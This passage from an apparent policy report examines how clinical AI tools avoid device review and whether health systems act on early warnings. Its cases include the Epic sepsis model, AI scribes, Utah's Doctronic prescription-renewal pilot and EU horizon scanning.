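The FDA relaxed its reading of these conditions on 6 January 2026, when it replaced its 2022 guidance. It reissued the new document on 29 January with a minor correction. Software that gives one recommendation instead of a list still fails the third condition, so it is legally a device. The main change, as the law firm Covington explains in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), is that the FDA will exercise enforcement discretion if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. This means that the FDA does not intend to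 enforce the device rules against the tool.

The FDA's examples of software that is not under full oversight include tools that recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms and history, and tools that predict someone's future risk of heart disease. A tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours remains under full oversight, because a doctor has too little time to check its reasoning.

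Horizon scanners won't find device applications for exempt software or software under enforcement discretion. The maker first decides whether its product qualifies, including whether only one option is "clinically appropriate", which doctors may dispute. The FDA could later disagree, but only if it learned of the product.

Makers who follow the FDA's advice on the fourth condition give users a description of the training data and the validation results, which many public summaries of cleared devices lack. Makers don't have to publish this description, but a scanning unit could ask a hospital that uses the tool for a copy.

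### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, the American supplier of patient record systems, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score every 15 minutes. The model had no FDA clearance. Hundreds of hospitals that already used Epic's records adopted it without needing a new supplier.

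The first large independent test came three years later. Researchers at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, examined 38,455 hospital stays, including 2,552 in which the patient developed sepsis. The model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Epic's fact sheet had put the figure at 76–83%, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* in Becker's Hospital Review.

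*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that, at the usual alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases and 12% of its alerts were right. In the Michigan data, it missed about 1,700 patients with sepsis and raised alerts on about 7,000 patients, most of whom never developed sepsis.

Much of the gap arose because Epic and the researchers defined sepsis differently. Epic had used billing codes. In Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers called these imprecise but said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong. A hospital reading the fact sheet would have had little reason to suspect that the definition mattered so much.

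Later research raised a different doubt about the model, which used information such as antibiotic orders that doctors often place because they already suspect sepsis. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 hospitalised adults. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 53%, barely better than chance, when they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, while an alert could still serve as an early warning.

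The Epic sepsis model's accuracy also varied by hospital in a study of more than 800,000 patient encounters at nine hospitals, described in Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Good performance at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would perform well at another.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and each hospital can tune it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, with the old version running silently for comparison. They set the alert threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

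| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks a patient with sepsis above one without | 65–84% of the time | 82–92% of the time |
| Alerted patients who develop sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version did better at every site, and its correct alerts typically came between 1.4 and 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 at one health system to 37 at another, so a hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts.

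The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. At the Michigan site they made up 30% of cases, so the model gave advance warning of about 42% of all sepsis there. Clinicians may well have spotted many of these patients without the model, because they were already ill on arrival.

The sepsis model looks less accurate when judged by individual scores than by hospital stays. A patient may receive dozens of scores during a stay, and the stay-level evaluation counts the model as correct if any score is high before sepsis begins. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the new version ranked patients correctly 86% of the time by hospital stay but only 62% of the time by individual score. The model gave about 24 false alerts for each true one, which the researchers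 thought clinicians would probably not tolerate.

According to Epic, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals used the new version by August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan results. An Epic spokesperson told health technology journalist Vaidya that a critical 2026 review of the company's tools had relied largely on studies of first-generation models.

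The FDA now lists as an example of a device software that detects sepsis from patient records and raises an alarm, because the doctor has to act quickly. By that standard, the Epic model was never a good candidate for the exemption. Its history shows that a tool can spread widely when its maker doesn't apply for review and the regulator doesn't act.

A search of the FDA's databases in 2018 would have found nothing, and no large independent test of the model appeared until 2021. But the IT department of any hospital using Epic could have described the model when it first became available. Asking a few hospitals each year which predictive features they have switched on would be an easy way to find the next one.

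### Scribes and the point where a note becomes a device

In the US, an AI scribe that only turns a consultation into a note generally needs no clearance. The FDA's guidance lists patient summaries and discharge papers among the functions that can be exempt. In radiology, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the FDA would use enforcement discretion for software that summarises a radiologist's findings and adds a specific diagnostic recommendation for the radiologist to review. Software that derives the findings from the image is still a device.

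The FDA counts software as a device if it diagnoses bronchitis from the sound of someone coughing or reciting sentences. AI scribes already record patients' voices, so a supplier could turn one into a diagnostic device with a software update and no new equipment.

AI scribes are more likely to count as medical devices in England than in Australia. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and GP practices that a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device, and that they should use only products with at least Class I registration from the MHRA. Australia's Therapeutic Goods Administration doesn't count a scribe as a device if it only transcribes or summarises the conversation, but it does if the scribe proposes a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician never mentioned.

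| What the scribe does | United States | England | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribes speech | Not a device | Probably not a device | Not a device |
| Summarises the conversation | Generally not a device | Probably a device | Not a device |
| Suggests a diagnosis to the clinician | Often exempt if the clinician can check the basis | Device | Device |
| Diagnoses illness from the sound of the voice | Device | Device | Device |

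A company might sell the same scribe in Boston, Sydney and London but have to register it only in London, so scanners in the US or Australia could search the MHRA's public register for scribes that are missing from their own regulator's records. The register won't help them choose between products, though, because makers of Class I devices generally declare for themselves that they meet the rules.

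Registration also depends on what the maker says the scribe is for. In the MHRA's AI Airlock, one in five notes from the scribe TORTUS showed signs of going beyond its intended purpose, even with the safeguards switched on. A scribe registered as a note-taker can therefore act like decision support in some consultations.

The evidence that scribes save time is weaker than the marketing suggests. Family doctors in Ontario reported saving about three hours a week. A randomised trial at UCLA Health, published in late 2025, assigned 238 doctors in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to their usual practice. Doctors using Nabla cut their time per note by about 9.5% compared with the control group. Those using Microsoft's DAX showed no significant reduction.

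For a doctor who spends 90 minutes a day on notes, a 9.5% saving is less than nine minutes. The doctors used the scribes in only about a third of their visits, so the saving per use was probably larger. Self-reports may also capture benefits that a timer misses, such as being able to look at the patient instead of the screen. But a health system that expects scribes to free up time for extra appointments should measure the time saved before booking them.

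Few studies check AI-generated notes for errors against recordings of real consultations. Doctors in the UCLA trial reported occasional clinically significant inaccuracies, and Ontario's audit used only two simulated consultations. Neither gives an error rate that hospitals could use to compare products.

Scribes that don't go through device review usually still appear in purchasing records. Tender documents, lists of approved suppliers and NHS contract notices name products and often describe their functions, as Ontario's profile of Heidi did.

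### Chatbots, wellness apps and medical search

Device law usually doesn't cover general chatbots because it depends on the purpose the maker intends. OpenAI offers ChatGPT as an assistant for almost anything, so when a GP asks it about treatment options, the medical purpose is the GP's, not the company's. This rule is reasonable for a search engine or a calculator, whose makers can't answer for every use. It works less well for a chatbot whose maker knows that millions of people consult it about their symptoms.

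Consumer health assistants are harder to classify because their makers invite medical questions. The FDA states that software giving recommendations to patients or carers meets the definition of a device, but in practice it leaves many low-risk products alone, including "general wellness" products that encourage healthy habits. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* advises makers who want their products handled this way to avoid features that could imply diagnosis or medical management. OpenAI took a similar approach when it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, stating that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

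The line between health information and diagnosis can be thin, and a patient with chest pain is unlikely to care which one an answer counts as. Doctronic, an American company, had handled more than 14 million chats through its free chatbot when it applied to Utah for permission to renew prescriptions. It told the state that the chatbot helps people understand their health better, which sounds like information. In the same document, it cited its own study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which its AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time and its treatment plan matched 99.2% of the time.

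OpenEvidence, which most of the AI users in Bagla's hospital survey chose, probably falls under the decision support exemption in the US. It serves health professionals, draws on journals and guidelines, and shows its sources so a doctor can check an answer. The FDA excludes software intended for urgent decisions from the exemption. A doctor could still ask OpenEvidence about a patient who has just collapsed, but the exemption depends on the product's intended purpose, not on how a doctor uses it. The EU has no equivalent exemption, so someone scanning in Europe might find a certificate for a product of this kind that has no US record.

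None of these products has to appear in a trial registry, a purchasing record or a device database before people start using it. The company's launch announcement is the earliest sign that the product exists. Surveys of doctors and patients are the earliest reliable sign that people use it for health care.

### Utah and the prescription renewals

Since January 2026, Doctronic's AI has processed prescription renewals for patients in Utah. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to do this. Utah waived its own requirements, and the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene. Under the FDA's guidance on decision support, the software seems to be a device, since it deals with patients and reaches a specific treatment decision.

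Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend enforcement of state rules for companies that want to test AI products. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the terms for Doctronic. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed it in October 2025. The state licensing division agreed not to take action over unlicensed practice, or against a doctor who acts only as the named prescriber and doesn't deal with the patient. The agreement lasts 12 months from signing, so it needed its one permitted extension to continue past October 2026.

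A patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or label. Doctronic checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national prescription network. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a doctor.

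The list of about 190 permitted drugs includes vitamins and hay fever tablets, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart rhythm drug flecainide. Renewing any of the last three without noticing a change in the patient's health could do serious harm.

The agreement loosens medical review in three phases:

| Phase | Patients | Review by a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
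| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% of renewals |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the second phase differently, with the company sampling 10% of cases. Reviewing a tenth of 1,000 patients' renewals would leave about 900 patients without any medical check.

The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after it began. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred 28% to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information for the rest. After a second doctor reviewed the disputed cases, at least one of the two reviewers was satisfied in 97%. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's referrals overly cautious.

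These first-phase results are encouraging, but they don't show that the system is ready to work alone. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, although the state has started an independent review. In about 3% of renewals, neither doctor was satisfied. These renewals weren't necessarily dangerous, but from the second phase onwards, about 30 such prescriptions in every 1,000 would reach the pharmacy before a doctor saw them.

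The reviewers also judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so if a patient forgot to mention a fainting spell, the doctor wouldn't know about it either. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to the patient's existing health record a condition of the pilot. It compared the benefits of that access with what doctors ordinarily know when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair because many renewals involve no conversation with the patient.

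The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and no strong evidence of benefit about three months into the pilot. Outside testers had found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system. The first phase is too small to rule out rare harm, because even if none of its 250 patients were seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%.

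The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live, and asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) replied that a doctor was approving every renewal in the first phase, and promised to involve the board more in future. The board and the office have since set up a working group.

In *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in *JAMA Health Forum*, Michelle Mello of Stanford credits the pilot with meaningful safeguards. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, she also warns that the contract leaves Doctronic's responsibility for injuries unclear, and that a supplier can change a tool significantly once people have accepted it. Doctronic already hopes to add injectable drugs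 to its list after showing that the system is safe.

Utah's programme is the best-documented way around device review. The state has published the agreement, the drug list, the results and its correspondence with the board, but they are on its commerce department's website, where few people looking for medical technology would search. Scanners could watch the agencies that run such programmes, including those in Texas and Wyoming. Doctronic has also talked to regulators in Arizona.

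The parties signed the agreement about ten weeks before the launch. Utah treats companies' applications as protected records, so a scanner may not be able to see them earlier. A scanner might have had more notice from the company's published claims, since a firm that compares its AI with doctors on diagnosis and treatment plans probably intends to do more than provide information.

### What Britain's commission proposed

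The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025 to advise on new rules. Neowin's *UK launches National Commission to accelerate NHS access to AI* reported that one of the Commission's priorities was faster access to assistants that take notes for doctors. The Commission's remit went beyond medical devices to include accountability, clinical practice and how hospitals manage AI, according to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026).

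HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026) reports that the commission received 761 responses to a call for evidence, and that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was sufficient. People who answer such a call tend to have strong views, so the figure doesn't measure opinion across the NHS.

The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The Royal College of Radiologists' *RCR welcomes expert commission's blueprint for healthcare AI regulation* lists the main ones: faster access to safe and effective AI, continuous monitoring of AI-enabled medical devices in use, public access to safety information, and tougher powers to protect patients. HTN reports that the commission also wants more openness about when AI is part of a patient's care, and predictable ways for developers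 to talk to regulators early.

Published safety information would help horizon scanners most, especially if it covered faults in products that stay on sale. Early conversations with regulators could also give advance notice, but only if the MHRA published some details, perhaps just the product type and intended use.

The college describes the monitoring as covering AI-enabled medical devices. That would include scribes that summarise, which NHS England already treats as probable devices. It might not include general chatbots, so a GP's use of ChatGPT could remain as invisible as it is now. Openness about AI in patients' care could help if it required practices to record every AI tool their staff use, including tools the practice didn't buy.

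### The case for light rules

Supporters of light regulation point to patients who can't get care now. In its application, Doctronic said that all but five of Utah's counties were short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A patient who runs out of blood pressure tablets and can't get an appointment may simply stop taking them. If the patient would otherwise get no renewal, it is unfair to compare the AI with a careful doctor who has the full record.

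Another argument against device review is that companies may update software every few weeks, and a lengthy review of each version could keep patients on an older and worse one. Critics of the FDA's 2022 guidance, including the chair of the Senate's health committee, argued that it imposed conditions Congress had never written into the law and held back useful products.

The Epic model gives some support to the view that clinical AI tools can be corrected without a regulator. Researchers published their criticism in 2021, and Epic released a better version in 2022 without being ordered to. But the correction depended on a university hospital with the data and staff to test the model. Hospitals without those resources had to wait, and many were still using the old version in 2025.

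Light regulation relies most heavily on clinicians to check the software's output. The law's fourth condition assumes that a professional who can review a recommendation will do so. The FDA warns in its guidance about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice or fail to act because no alert appeared, and both errors are more likely under time pressure.

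Clinicians may not reliably catch errors in what AI assistants write. In a simulation published in 2025, 20 American primary care doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts, four of which contained planted errors. Only one doctor corrected all four, and the doctors sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited. The study was small and the patients were invented, and doctors may take more care when a real person will read the reply. Still, these doctors had the patient's chart and no emergency to deal with.

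Reviewers in Utah questioned 9% of renewals, so people whose whole task is checking can find problems. But they were in a closely watched pilot, and a busy doctor signing a scribe's notes at the end of a clinic works under different conditions.

I would trust a clinician's review of an AI scribe's note more than a clinician's review of a medical chatbot's answer about an unfamiliar drug, because the doctor heard the conversation that the note records. Regulators could ask makers to measure how many errors remain after clinicians have checked the output, which would be a much better basis for an exemption than the fact that clinicians are able to check it.

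Scanning units don't have to wait for such a rule. The table shows where they could look now.

| How the tool avoids device review | Public record | Earliest visible signal |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support that is exempt or that the regulator leaves alone, such as Epic's sepsis model | Usually none before independent studies appear | Record suppliers' release notes; hospital IT departments |
| AI scribe | MHRA register for many scribes that summarise; usually none in the US or Australia | Tenders, supplier lists and product pages |
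| General chatbot or consumer health assistant | Usually none | Launch announcement, then surveys of patients and staff |
| Medical search tool for clinicians | Usually none in the US; possibly a certificate in the EU | Launch announcement, then surveys of clinicians |
| State waiver, as in Utah | Agreement, drug list and results on a state website | Laws that create waiver programmes; companies' studies comparing their AI with doctors |

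## Whether health systems act on early warnings

Suppose a scanning unit spots a new prediction feature, like Epic's first sepsis model, in a health record supplier's release notes and correctly warns that it will perform badly. The warning helps patients only if somebody then tests the feature, limits its use or leaves it switched off. That depends largely on whether the warning reaches someone deciding whether or how to use the feature.

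### Drugs and devices in England

In 2012, Packer, Fung and Stevens analysed ten years of work by England's horizon scanning centre. They found that its briefings on drugs fed directly into NICE's decisions, while its briefings on devices had no clear national route to decision-makers.

A correct early warning about a drug started a procedure that led to a decision. NICE's *Topic selection and scoping flowchart* (2014) sets out the steps. The centre filled in a form for each drug it identified through UK PharmaScan. NICE compared the form with its criteria and asked for a full briefing on the drugs it put on its A list. NICE, the health department and NHS England then agreed what an assessment should cover, and a minister formally referred the drug to NICE. NICE expected a short report at least 20 months before launch, according to *Ready for the future?* (Vogler, 2022), a survey of European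 scanning systems.

NICE has since opened an "early use" route for devices and software that could meet a national need. A scan of AI tools could feed into this process, as the drug briefings fed into the older one. But NICE chooses products for their promise, so it is unlikely to pick a tool that hospitals should avoid, and there is still no obvious place to send a warning about one.

The number of bodies that could receive a warning makes this worse. Garcia Gonzalez-Moral's team mapped the UK bodies that make decisions about health care, and the MIST paper gives the total as 39 in its methods and 32 in its results. The team sorted them into seven groups, from regulators and guideline writers to hospitals and "innovation accelerators". A unit worried about an AI scribe could reasonably write to the MHRA, NHS England, a royal college or every hospital, and each might assume another was dealing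 with it.

The paper also lists ten uses of horizon scanning and the UK bodies that each one mainly serves. The uses include speeding up appropriate adoption and identifying business opportunities, but not refusing or withdrawing a technology. Early warning mainly serves advisory bodies, regulators and accelerators. Hospitals appear under other uses, such as planning, although they would have to make the decision to refuse a technology.

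### Systems where a warning starts a decision

Norway has one of the closest links between scanning and decisions. Since 2013 it has had a national system for introducing new technologies into hospital care, and the system covers devices as well as drugs. Vogler explains that a scanning notice goes to a committee of state and regional representatives, who decide what kind of assessment the technology needs. This can be a short assessment by a hospital, a comparison with one alternative by the medicines agency, or a full assessment by the public health institute. If Norwegian scanners spotted the start-up's X-ray software, the committee would at least have to decide how it should be assessed.

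Few countries have anything similar. Of the 44 countries in Vogler's 2019 survey, which covered only medicines, six scanned systematically for some new drugs, four did some scanning and 34 reported none. The six tended to use the results to decide whether to assess a drug and start price negotiations.

Cost was a large part of why governments wanted early warnings. The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir arrived in 2014 at a very high price, and policymakers admitted they weren't prepared. Several governments then called for earlier notice of what companies were developing. AI tools rarely cause that kind of price shock, since an AI scribe costs little per doctor and a general chatbot may be free. Finance ministries therefore have much less reason to read a warning about ChatGPT than one about a gene therapy, which they would act on at once.

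Sharing the scanning between countries saves work, but somebody still has to turn the results into local decisions. Belgium, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Austria and Ireland cooperate on new medicines through the Beneluxa initiative, which led to a wider joint scanning body in 2019. For *Opportunities and Challenges in Cross-Country Collaboration* (2024), Claessens, Lammens and colleagues interviewed 16 people from industry and public bodies about this work. The interviewees valued the shared data but said it needed careful interpretation for each national system. Such interpretation is probably harder for AI tools, because the same AI scribe can be a medical device in England and an ordinary office tool in the United States.

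### Article 22 and the first European report

The EU has put horizon scanning into law. *Regulation (EU) 2021/2282* (2021) set up joint assessments of new health technologies, which began in January 2025, and its Article 22 deals with emerging ones.

A subgroup of the Coordination Group, the body of national representatives that runs the joint work, writes the reports. The reports must cover technologies that could have a major impact on patients, public health or health systems, and estimate their clinical, organisational and financial effects. According to EUPATI's patient guide, *Horizon Scanning work according to the HTAR*, the subgroup collects data from study registries, scientific reports, the European Medicines Agency, the EU's device coordination group, developers and experts, who may include patients. The findings go into the Coordination Group's annual work programme, and the public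 gets a version of the reports without confidential details.

This definition is broad enough to include an AI tool that would change how hospitals staff their X-ray departments, but the subgroup has interpreted its task more narrowly. MTRC, a consultancy that follows European reimbursement, reports that the 2025 scan covered only technologies that the EU might jointly assess in 2026. According to HealthManagement (2025), for devices that means classes IIb and III, plus the highest-risk laboratory tests. The device must also have gone through review by an EU expert panel, which device law reserves mainly for high-risk implants and some devices that give or remove drugs.

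These rules exclude nearly all clinical AI. Chatbots have no risk class, and scribes that count as devices are usually in the lowest one. ChestLink and Vara's mammography software are in class IIb, but as diagnostic software they would not normally go before the panel. Medical Device Regulatory Guide's *EU 2021/2282 Regulation on Health Technology Assessment* lists the use of AI among the criteria for selecting devices, but this can only help a product that already meets the other conditions.

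The subgroup's January 2026 report on technologies identified in 2025 lists 15 devices by generic category and names no products. Eight are artificial joints and similar implants, four are powered implants, and there is a category for heart and circulation devices, so few, if any, are likely to be AI tools. The European Office of Cyprus relayed the Commission's news that the report had informed the 2026 work programme, so it does influence decisions, but those have so far been about medicines. The Brussels Times' *Conditional drug approval marks pivotal moment in new EU health assessments* counted 18 joint assessments in 2026, all for cancer drugs or advanced therapies such as gene therapies.

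Even if the subgroup had included AI tools in the public report, a hospital could not have used it to avoid a particular one. The subgroup could fix part of this without a change in the law by adding a separate list of technologies that fall outside joint assessment but could still have a major impact.

### What happened after the warnings

Some evidence suggests that early warnings slow the adoption of new technologies. Researchers traced the spread of four drugs, including sildenafil (Viagra), and two devices, brain stimulators and drug-coated stents, in ten countries. Higher health spending and HTA reports or other guidance were consistently associated with greater use. Early warning activity and national decisions on coverage were more often associated with lower use.

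This is an association among ten countries, and it could have other explanations. Agencies may issue warnings mostly about expensive, disputed technologies that would have spread slowly anyway. Scanning alone also can't explain the differences between countries, because Canada, Switzerland and Sweden were generally high users of new technology and Spain, Denmark and the UK were low users, yet all six took part in the network that became EuroScan.

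The main argument that scanning may add little comes from Australia. Since 1998, a national committee has fully assessed new medical technologies before the government subsidises them in private health care. Horizon scanning began there in 2004, mainly for public hospitals. The argument is that a system like the committee's doesn't need scanners, because a company that wants the subsidy has to come forward and submit its evidence.

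The argument is convincing for products that need a subsidy. It also suggests that scanning is most useful for products that never have to go before the committee, such as a scribe that a clinic pays for itself or a chatbot that a doctor opens in a browser. Others in Australia wanted more scanning. *Steering without navigation equipment*, a 2009 critique of the country's health policy, called for the capacity to seek out new technologies and to ensure or block their spread. The Australian Department of Health's *Health Technology Assessment Policy and Methods Review* (2024) recommended reforms that included horizon scanning. In 2026 the drug industry's trade body said the government had implemented none of the review's 50 recommendations, according to Mallesons' *Is the Pharmaceutical Benefits Scheme keeping up with global medical innovation*. The trade body was campaigning for faster access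 to medicines, so it had reason to stress the delay.

Brazil has published one of the more detailed accounts of what happened after its horizon scanning reports. *Horizon scanning in Brazil* (Gomes, Mata and colleagues, 2019) reviews 80 documents that the national HTA committee's scanning team produced between January 2014 and July 2018. The team had three members, whose combined hours on it came to less than half of one full-time job.

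Many of the early reports were for court cases. Brazilian patients can sue the health ministry for a drug, even one that no Brazilian regulator has approved. In 2015 some sued for metreleptin, which treats a rare disorder of body fat and would have cost more than $4 million a year. The scanners reported that the evidence for the drug was weak, and the ministry used such reports in its defence. The report was accurate and reached the right people on time, but the judges made the decision and ordered the ministry to pay.

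The committee was more receptive. While it was considering five drugs for psoriasis, the scanning team showed that 13 others were in development, some apparently more effective and three in tablet form. This intensified the debate about a preliminary recommendation against three of the five. In 2017 the ministry wrote horizon scanning into its rules to reduce lawsuits. Gomes and some co-authors worked in the ministry, and the study relies partly on their own observations, so it may overstate the team's influence.

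Of the 80 documents, 75 were about medicines and one was about software. The software document was an internal report for managers on the "Watson robot", presumably IBM's Watson, an AI system that the company sold to hospitals. Gomes and colleagues don't describe any decision that followed.

Evidence from Singapore, whose in-depth assessments include diagnostic AI, comes closer to showing an effect. The country's agency set up scanning partly to warn against the spread of low-value technologies. Ng and colleagues report that other policymakers cited some of the scanning reports in support of regulatory decisions, but don't identify the decisions, so it is unclear whether any concerned AI or kept a product out.

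In the United States, Medicare and private insurers each decide what to pay for, and no single body decides for the whole country as NICE does for England. The federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) ran a scanning system that has since been replaced by one at the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), which funds research comparing treatments. Some of the clearest users of their work are abroad. Vogler notes that Dutch scanning relied mainly on results from bodies such as AHRQ in its first years, and the Australian Department of Health used PCORI's reports on potentially disruptive technologies for its 2024 review. In these cases, scanners and reviewers used other scanners' work, which doesn't show that an American hospital changed its mind about a product.

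The best evidence on AI comes from the first Epic sepsis model. The Michigan results were in effect a correct and well-publicised warning, yet many organisations were still using the model four years later. Some may have tested it and found that it worked well enough on their own patients. But no organisation was required to test it, and no national body was responsible for asking whether they had.

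### Whether a warning advertises the product

A public warning can also advertise the product. The company with the X-ray software would probably welcome being on a national watch list, because it could show the entry to hospitals and investors as a sign that the health system takes the company seriously.

Some people in the field see faster adoption as a purpose of scanning. In *Health technology assessment and innovation*, Mundy, Forrest and colleagues (2024) argue that scanning can shorten the time before health systems pay for innovations. Their paper grew out of a forum of HTA agencies and companies, and one of the four authors works for the surgical robot maker Intuitive.

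The main example is HeartFlow, which uses AI to build a three-dimensional model of a patient's coronary arteries from a CT scan and estimate whether a narrowing restricts blood flow. It received approval in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2014, but few hospitals used it. After about three years of discussion with the company, NICE recommended the product in February 2017. Medicare began to pay for it that year, with support from NICE's guidance, and Japan followed in 2018.

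HeartFlow shows how much an official body's positive recommendation, based on a full assessment, can increase the use of an AI product. A line on a watch list would presumably do much less. The six-technology study supports this, since guidance was associated with greater use and early warnings with less. The wider use of HeartFlow also seems to have been justified, as NICE's updated review in 2021 found fewer invasive tests, fewer adverse events and lower costs.

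A warning is more likely to inadvertently advertise a product from a small company that hospitals have never heard of than a product they already know, such as ChatGPT.

Agencies can reduce the risk that companies use a warning as promotion by controlling who sees it and what it contains. Brazil's internal reports went only to the managers who had asked for them. This stops companies from quoting the reports but also keeps the information from other hospitals and from patients. The EU's report leaves out product names, so it can't promote a product or warn anyone about one. A better approach for a risky AI tool would be to name it, state the concern first, and say what evidence a hospital should ask for before using it. Such a report would warn hospitals and be difficult for the company to use in its marketing.

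### Refusing an update

Health systems usually refuse a technology when somebody asks them to pay for it. Clinical AI often arrives without that moment.

| How the tool arrives | Who can refuse it | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Drug or device that needs national funding | The payer, often on an HTA agency's advice | Pressure from patients and sometimes courts |
| Product that a hospital has to buy | The hospital or its purchasing agency | Scoring systems that let other strengths offset risks, as in Ontario |
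| New feature in software the hospital already has | Whoever controls the hospital's settings, if the supplier lets them leave it off | No purchase, so no automatic review |
| Free chatbot | The employer in theory, the user in practice | Employers often can't see who is using it |

The third row is the hardest for a national agency to influence. Neither NICE nor a purchasing body has a natural reason to look at a feature that comes with a routine update. A regulator can act if the feature is a medical device, but it may have agreed to the change in advance or may never have heard of the product. The decision therefore falls to the hospital, often to an IT manager who may not regard it as clinical.

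A hospital's power to refuse new AI features depends on its contract and on the software's design. If the supplier delivers the features switched off, somebody has to choose to use them and can ask for evidence first. If they arrive switched on, the hospital has to notice them before it can object. Some updates can't be separated into parts, so a hospital that rejects a new AI model may also lose a security fix. Hospitals could ask for separate controls and advance notice when renewing a contract, and a group of hospitals that uses the same supplier would have more success than one hospital alone.

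Hospitals also differ in how well they can judge a feature. Some can test one on their own patients, as four health systems did with Epic's second sepsis model. Others, like Bagla's, have staff using AI tools that the hospital never endorsed. The King's Fund, a British health policy think tank, describes similar problems with medical technology in general. Clinicians in the same department disagree about an innovation, and NHS organisations run pilots without deciding what would count as success. The think tank is concerned that good products fail to spread, but a hospital that hasn't defined success also has no clear basis for stopping a bad one.

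An ordinary hospital can do some of the checking. If it runs a new alert silently, so that staff don't see the results, and about a fifth of the alerts are right, reviewing 250 of them would measure that share to within about five percentage points. At ten minutes each, the reviews would take a clinician about 42 hours. They would show how many false alarms nurses should expect, but not how many patients the model had missed. To estimate that, the hospital would also have to review patients for whom the model raised no alert.

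A scanning unit could make refusal easier by writing for the person who controls the settings. That person could not act on a general caution about predictive AI, so the warning would have to name the feature, the release that contains it and the setting that turns it off. It would also have to arrive before the hospital installs the update.
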